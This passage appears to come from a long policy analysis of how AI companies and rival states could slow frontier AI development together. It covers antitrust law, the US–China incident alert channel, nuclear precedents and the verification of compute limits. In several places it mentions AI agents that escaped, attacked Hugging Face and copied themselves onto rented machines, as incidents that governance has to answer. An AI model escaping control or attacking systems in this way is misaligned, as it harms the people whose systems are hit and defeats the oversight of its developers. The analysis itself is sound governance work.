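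There is therefore no good evidence yet that any company has slowed its research because a competitor did. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before from August to October, a period that includes several weeks after Amodei's essay. The delay in pretraining came later, so it may still have an effect. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's efforts to stay ahead encourage its rivals to race on capabilities as well as on safety.

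### What counts as an illegal agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Even an unwritten understanding between competitors can count as an agreement. But a company that independently decides to slow down has not made an agreement, even if it decided after watching a rival. Felstead notes that courts have rejected the view that companies break this law merely by adjusting to each other's behaviour.

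OpenAI's charter shows how small the difference can be between a company's own decision and an agreement with a rival. The company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could probably decide to stop competing on its own, but assisting the rival would presumably require the rival's consent, which could turn the promise into an agreement.

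Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning that courts don't consider the justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. A joint pause looks a lot like a restriction on output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release their products.

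A court might still apply the rule of reason. Judges sometimes do so when they have little experience with an arrangement, or when a product couldn't exist without some cooperation. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game. Felstead thinks an independent auditor using objective tests would help companies argue for the rule of reason.

Even then, safety might not be an acceptable defence. An engineering association once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead suggests that judges might be more sympathetic about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of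 litigation and damages of three times the loss.

The law also conflicts with what makes cooperation stable. In the model, companies need clear commitments, quick detection of cheating and a penalty for it. Felstead points out that these same features help prove that an illegal agreement exists. If companies keep their commitments vague enough to be legally safe, the slowdown is therefore unlikely to last.

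### Safety standards and limits on output

Companies have much more freedom to agree on safety standards. When recognised standard-setting organisations develop standards, American law applies the rule of reason to them. Companies can also test each other's products without restricting what anyone sells. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's public models.

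If companies agree to test every model's resistance to jailbreaks in the same way before release, each can still release a model as soon as it passes, and a company with better safeguards may release first. If they instead agree not to train a larger model before June, even a company that has solved the safety problem must wait. The June agreement is therefore much easier to challenge under antitrust law as a limit on output.

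Some cases fall in between, such as a test that no existing model can pass, which would work like a ban whatever the companies called it. Good intentions also don't make every agreement acceptable. If companies agreed on a minimum price for their safest models to pay for more safety research, a court could treat this as ordinary price fixing.

Antitrust law should be a smaller obstacle to incident response. A company that warns its rivals about a stolen password or an escaped agent isn't limiting anyone's output. The companies would mainly need to avoid discussing prices, release dates and other commercial plans.

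### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California on 18 September. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would reduce the value of a subscription. The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers across the country and seek triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

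The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It cites Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's remark that OpenAI needn't wait for one as evidence of intent. Stan notes that the complaint does not allege the safety concerns are fake.

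Public statements can be evidence of an agreement, just as private emails can, but these are fairly weak evidence. Musk's three words contain no promise to slow down, and Hassabis said the details remained open. Lehane's confirmation of private work is more useful to the plaintiffs because it shows direct contact, although companies can discuss safety without agreeing on a pace. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something, which is difficult with so little evidence of a joint slowdown.

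The case could discourage cooperation even if it fails. If a judge lets it proceed, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents about the companies' talks. Executives who expect this may avoid the talks or keep them too general to be useful. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

### Would a waiver help?

Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which officials would not have to join. According to Fortune, Altman replied that OpenAI could begin work without an exemption or new legislation. Both may be right, because companies can bring in evaluators and discuss safety tests under existing law, but agreeing on a common limit on the speed of development carries much more legal risk.

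The main argument for a waiver is that uncertainty discourages even useful and lawful cooperation. Felstead supports a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop companies from using safety as cover for ordinary collusion. He opposes a general exemption because the AI industry is already highly concentrated.

How well a waiver protects companies depends on who grants it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could promise not to sue, but Felstead notes that state attorneys general still could. Customers can also sue. A promise from the two agencies wouldn't have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit, so only Congress could reliably protect companies from similar ones.

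Guidance would be easier to obtain. The two agencies had joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors until 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into whether to replace them. An article in Lawfare proposes that new guidance place good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Felstead would also like the guidance to explain when an arrangement to pause could receive the same treatment. Guidance can't guarantee how a judge will rule, but it would give cautious lawyers something to rely on.

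Opponents doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (*Washington Monthly*, 2026). They propose a structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Under existing law, such talks would be safest with a published agenda, an independent chair and no discussion of prices or release dates. This could work well for standards and warnings, but it wouldn't make a joint limit on output legal.

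A law requiring companies to pause would avoid most of the problem, since companies obeying it would not be conspiring with each other. It would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement. But Trump has rejected calls to slow AI, and Felstead considers legislation the least likely remedy in the near term.

None of these remedies would be quick enough if work on them began only after an alarm. Congress could instead authorise a short pause in advance. For example, companies could stop work on similar models for 30 days if an independent auditor found a specified danger, as long as they notified the Justice Department immediately. Officials could end the pause if it looked like a cover for something else. Companies could then act legally within hours, and the time limit would make abuse less profitable.

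### European law

An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe. The European Union's treaty also bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. Constantin explains that the European Commission stopped granting exemptions to individual agreements in 2004, so no EU official can issue the kind of waiver that Amodei wants from the US government.

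Companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement's benefits make it lawful, then defend that judgement if the Commission or a court challenges it. A safety standard could be lawful if it helped customers and restricted competition no more than necessary. A pause would be harder to defend, because the companies would have to show that delaying a technology benefits the customers who have to wait for it.

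European officials have created a limited safe harbour for standards that competitors agree on, but it covers only sustainability goals, such as environmental ones. They could create a similar one for AI safety, but nobody had asked them to when Constantin wrote in September. Until they create one, companies that paused together under an American waiver could still face an investigation in Europe.

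## Can rival states act together in time?

Even if American and European law let companies slow down together, neither could bind a developer in China. Governments would have to deal with each other directly. They could warn each other of an incident, help each other contain it, or keep to a shared limit on development. A government that gives a warning risks little more than embarrassment. Helping with containment may require a government to shut down computers on its own territory at a rival's request. A shared limit is the hardest, because each side gives up something valuable for months or years and has to trust that the other is doing the same.

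### The line between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's "misuse of AI" and the Chinese about "restrictions and pressure", according to *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024). Direct contact on AI safety then stopped for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina. It resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with President Xi Jinping to start a dialogue between their governments.

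The United States and China agreed on the alert channel much faster. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials on 20 September, leaving out the contentious subject of chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Six days later, both governments announced that they had agreed to set it up. They also announced a dialogue on AI risks for November and a planned memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

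The agreement lacks detail, though. Bessent said in November that the two countries would alert each other to serious incidents and exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November and said they both favoured at least minimal guardrails, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't got into definitions (B.T.'s *Trump* (2026)).

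Afterwards, Bessent emphasised a different result, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). By early December, there was no public report that the alert channel was operating or that anyone had used it in an AI incident.

A hotline between rival states doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had one since 2008, but after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue modelled on the two countries' military maritime talks. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are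 regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. But China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022 over an American politician's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. An AI channel could also fail during a political crisis, when an unexplained attack would be most dangerous.

Who answers also matters. Fudan University researchers, citing Reuters, write that the two countries' trade negotiators now handle most of the coordination on AI. The negotiators meet often and already know each other, but they can't read an agent's logs and may be tempted to trade away a safety measure for a tariff concession. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that if no agency can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action, support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process", which fairly describes what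 existed in early December.

Government AI institutes have a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have tested AI agents together and published points of agreement on automated testing. However, China was not among its ten founding members in 2024, and its published work covers how to measure models, not how to respond when one escapes. There is no public record of the network handling an incident.

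The 29 founding members of a newer body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, signed its agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. According to Asia Times, the countries that joined China in AI partnerships there were mainly from the global South. Neither body can replace a direct line between Washington and Beijing.

### What the nuclear precedents support

Supporters of a communication channel between rival states for AI risks often cite the hotline between Moscow and Washington. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader. The two governments signed a hotline agreement the following June.

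Another common example is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted after the Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet Union had said nothing publicly about the explosion for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation.

| Agreement | Event before it | Time to agreement | Time until it was working or in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline | End of the Cuban missile crisis, 28 October 1962 | Almost 8 months | 10 months |
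| Nuclear accident notification | Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | 5 months | 6 months |
| US–China AI channel | Attack on Hugging Face, 11 July 2026 | 11 weeks | Not known to be working after almost 5 months |

The AI channel looks quick in this comparison, but the two governments had already agreed to talk when the July attack happened, so the attack may not have led to the channel.

The hotline was quick to arrange because it involved only two governments and simple equipment, teleprinters connected by cable. The Chernobyl convention had many more parties, but the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and had published guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents the year before. Experts turned those guidelines into a treaty text in about four weeks, which is good evidence for Chatham House's advice to draft agreements before a crisis. Both agreements also required little sacrifice,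 since nobody had to give up a missile or close a reactor.

The hotline also shows how a warning can prevent a misunderstanding. When the leaders first used it in a crisis, during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship and were not joining the war. An AI channel could do something similar. If agents like OpenAI's had broken into a Chinese government network, it would have looked to Beijing like an attack by an American company. A prompt message explaining that it was an accident might have prevented retaliation, if China believed it. Including the addresses and accounts the agents had used could make the message more credible, because Chinese engineers could check them against their own records.

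The comparison fails mainly because AI incidents are harder to detect. Radiation from Chernobyl drifted across borders, so the Soviet Union couldn't hide the accident for long. An escaped agent leaves no such trace, and Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI contacted it. The two governments also controlled their own missiles, and the Soviet state ran the reactor, whereas an AI company may know about an incident for weeks before its government does. Australia, for example, learned of the Medicare breach months late. A report about an AI agent could also reveal a new way of breaking into computers, while a report about a reactor accident gives away few military secrets.

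Even the nuclear system has gaps. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. French scientists traced it to an area near the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no country has admitted to the release. The amounts in Europe were harmless, so a government could argue that it had no duty to report the release. An AI agreement that covers only "serious" incidents would let governments make the same argument.

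### What happens when a warning arrives

A government that receives a warning needs somebody to act on it. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led a comparison of 24 countries, 13 of them high-income, for the World Internet Conference, a body based in China. The team used public information up to 31 August 2026 to grade each country on 22 indicators. These fall into six groups:

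- institutions and organisation
- technical safety and evaluation
- verification and compliance
- monitoring, early warning and response
- accountability for agents, open models and supply chains
- international coordination and help with building capacity

The highest two of five grades mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements". The results for the indicators that matter most in an emergency were:

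| Indicator | Share of countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Taking part in international bodies | More than half |
| Incident response, recovery and review | About 40% |
| Cross-border warnings, case sharing and joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | About a quarter |
| Controls on deployed models | About a fifth |

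Under 30 per cent means at most seven of the 24 countries. Most governments in the sample belong to an international body on AI, but few have a regular way to warn their neighbours or have practised doing so. Notification is a weak point in the response-time condition between states as well as within companies.

These grades measure what governments have published, not how well their plans work. A country could score well for monitoring without any view inside an AI laboratory, and a secret emergency plan wouldn't count. The cut-off date also falls before the agreement between China and the United States. The low figures are probably more reliable than the high ones, because a government is unlikely to run regular exercises with other countries without anyone mentioning it.

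China has put AI into its general emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention, as Zhang and colleagues explain. The system dates from the early 2000s and assigns responsibilities in advance. Chinese law divides any emergency into four phases:

1. Prevention and preparedness
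2. Monitoring and early warning
3. Response and rescue
4. Recovery and reconstruction

Guidelines from September 2025 apply these phases to generative AI services. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. An official who received an American alert would therefore have a framework for classifying it and passing it on, whereas American officials largely lack one.

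The framework has not yet been tested in a frontier AI emergency, though. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese measures mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. The guidelines cover services, so they may not apply to an internal research model like the one behind the July attack. A Chinese framework from 2025 sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable danger, including loss of control, but it comes from a nonprofit laboratory and a social enterprise, and companies don't have to adopt it.

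A clear chain of command also works only if subordinates report bad news to their superiors. China built this system after the SARS epidemic of 2003, in which officials at first concealed the number of cases in Beijing.

### Helping to contain an incident

No two rival states have yet contained an AI incident together, so the evidence is indirect. If an American agent copied itself onto rented machines in several countries, the United States would ask each government to find the machines, preserve their logs and disconnect them. Each government would need legal authority over its own cloud companies and enough technical detail to find the right machines without shutting down hospitals or banks. Even OpenAI needed ten days in July to find every version of its own models.

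The closest precedent comes from police operations against criminal networks of hijacked computers. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries, including the United States, Germany and Ukraine, seized control of a large network called Emotet. But the operation followed about two years of investigation, and the governments involved were broadly friendly. Police could also choose when to act, because the software was not planning against them, as an advanced AI might.

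Chernobyl also led countries to adopt a convention on assistance after a nuclear accident, on the same day as the notification convention. It is less famous but more useful here. It lets a country ask for help directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the country that asks remains in charge of the work on its own territory. A similar rule for AI could settle one of the most sensitive questions in advance. China and the United States would each disconnect the machines on their own territory, and neither would send investigators to the other unless invited.

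Governments would have to accept some risk in sharing evidence. A list of addresses and accounts reveals little, but a full description of how an agent broke in could help the other side's hackers. Governments could agree to send the list immediately and decide later whether to share the rest.

Rehearsals would expose many of these problems with little effort. Qiao and colleagues point to an April 2026 exercise in which the World Health Organization had countries practise responding to a disease outbreak. American and Chinese officials could begin with a two-hour exercise about an agent that has escaped from a private company and is attacking both countries. The RAND players wanted a back channel to China in every run, and an exercise would show whether the new one could carry the information they needed. But Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, notes that China has not publicly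 set out a clear agenda for the dialogue. The centre considers the July attack a reason to keep communicating.

### Checking a shared limit

A limit on development requires that each country can tell whether the other is complying. Verification usually starts with compute, because the largest training runs are hard to hide.

| Method | What it can reveal | Usable today? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
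| Counting chips | How much compute a country could have | Partly, from sales and customs records | Smuggled chips, and Chinese-made ones unless China opens its factories |
| Watching large data centres from outside | Their size, construction and rough power supply | Yes, with satellite images and public records | What the chips are doing, and small or hidden sites |
| Inspections | How many chips a site has and how they are connected | Technically, but no AI agreement gives inspectors access | Work done between visits |
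| Reports of training runs | The compute a developer used and when | Yes, under domestic law | Runs the developer doesn't declare |
| Chips that record their own use | Whether a declared run really took place as described | Only proposed | Older chips, and any that somebody has tampered with |

The European Union already requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks if a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order required reports for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

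The accuracy required of the chip count depends on the limit. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and spends 40 per cent of its capacity on useful work completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.9 million chip-days. A country that had hidden 10,000 such chips would need about 290 days, which gives inspectors a reasonable chance of detecting the run. With 100,000 hidden chips, it would need only 29 days. Both periods shorten as chips get faster, so the count would have to become more accurate every year.

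Declared chips are easier to check, at least in theory. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on. The developer would hand over a record of each training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether they got the same fingerprints. If they found a fingerprint on a chip that matched no declared run, they would know the chip had been used for a secret one.

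Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a country secretly used 1 per cent of its declared chips for a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing all of them. However, sampling would cover only declared chips, and someone would first have to build the recording system into chips that both countries trust.

All of this works better for a cap on the size of training runs than for Amodei's proposed wait before a company uses a new model to improve later ones. A data centre consumes roughly the same power whether its models are answering customers or designing new models, so a satellite can't detect a violation. Checking the wait would require people inside the company with access to its internal records. Anthropic has accepted such people from METR, but letting in inspectors from a rival state would be far harder.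 Qiao and colleagues sensibly suggest combining reviews of a company's commitments, tests of its models' behaviour, and technical checks, but they don't describe a finished system.

### The compute gap

American export controls limit the chips China can buy. In November 2026, the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, and was probably "many years behind". He was defending the controls, so he may have overstated the gap.

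If China can't soon match the largest American training runs, a supporter of pacing can argue that the United States could slow down for a few months without losing its lead.

Bessent draws the opposite conclusion, telling CNBC that American laboratories need to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A country that might lose its lead also gains more by using it quickly. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expect American restrictions to push China toward making its own chips, which would eventually close the gap.

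American models are months ahead of Chinese ones. Mantell and Stewart estimate that open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese, match the cybersecurity skills of closed models after six or seven months. Chinese companies have also rented advanced chips in other countries, although the US restricted this in November. The US could therefore delay for weeks or a few months with less risk to its lead than if it paused for a year, which could be long enough for rivals to catch up unless they paused too.

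The gap also makes a bargain harder. If a cap on training fell between the two countries' current capacities, it would at first restrict only the United States. A cap low enough to restrict both would set the United States back far more. An equal waiting period would be fairer, but outsiders find that limit the hardest to check. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). A country that is behind in AI can take Xi's position more easily than one that is ahead.

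Diplomats could start with a narrower topic. The law scholar Gilad Abiri suggests in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the United States and China next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If a crisis came soon, the two countries could perhaps agree within weeks to declare their largest data centres, monitor each other's by satellite and admit a few inspectors. These measures might be enough to verify a short halt to the largest training runs, but they would not reveal whether a laboratory was using its existing models to design better ones.
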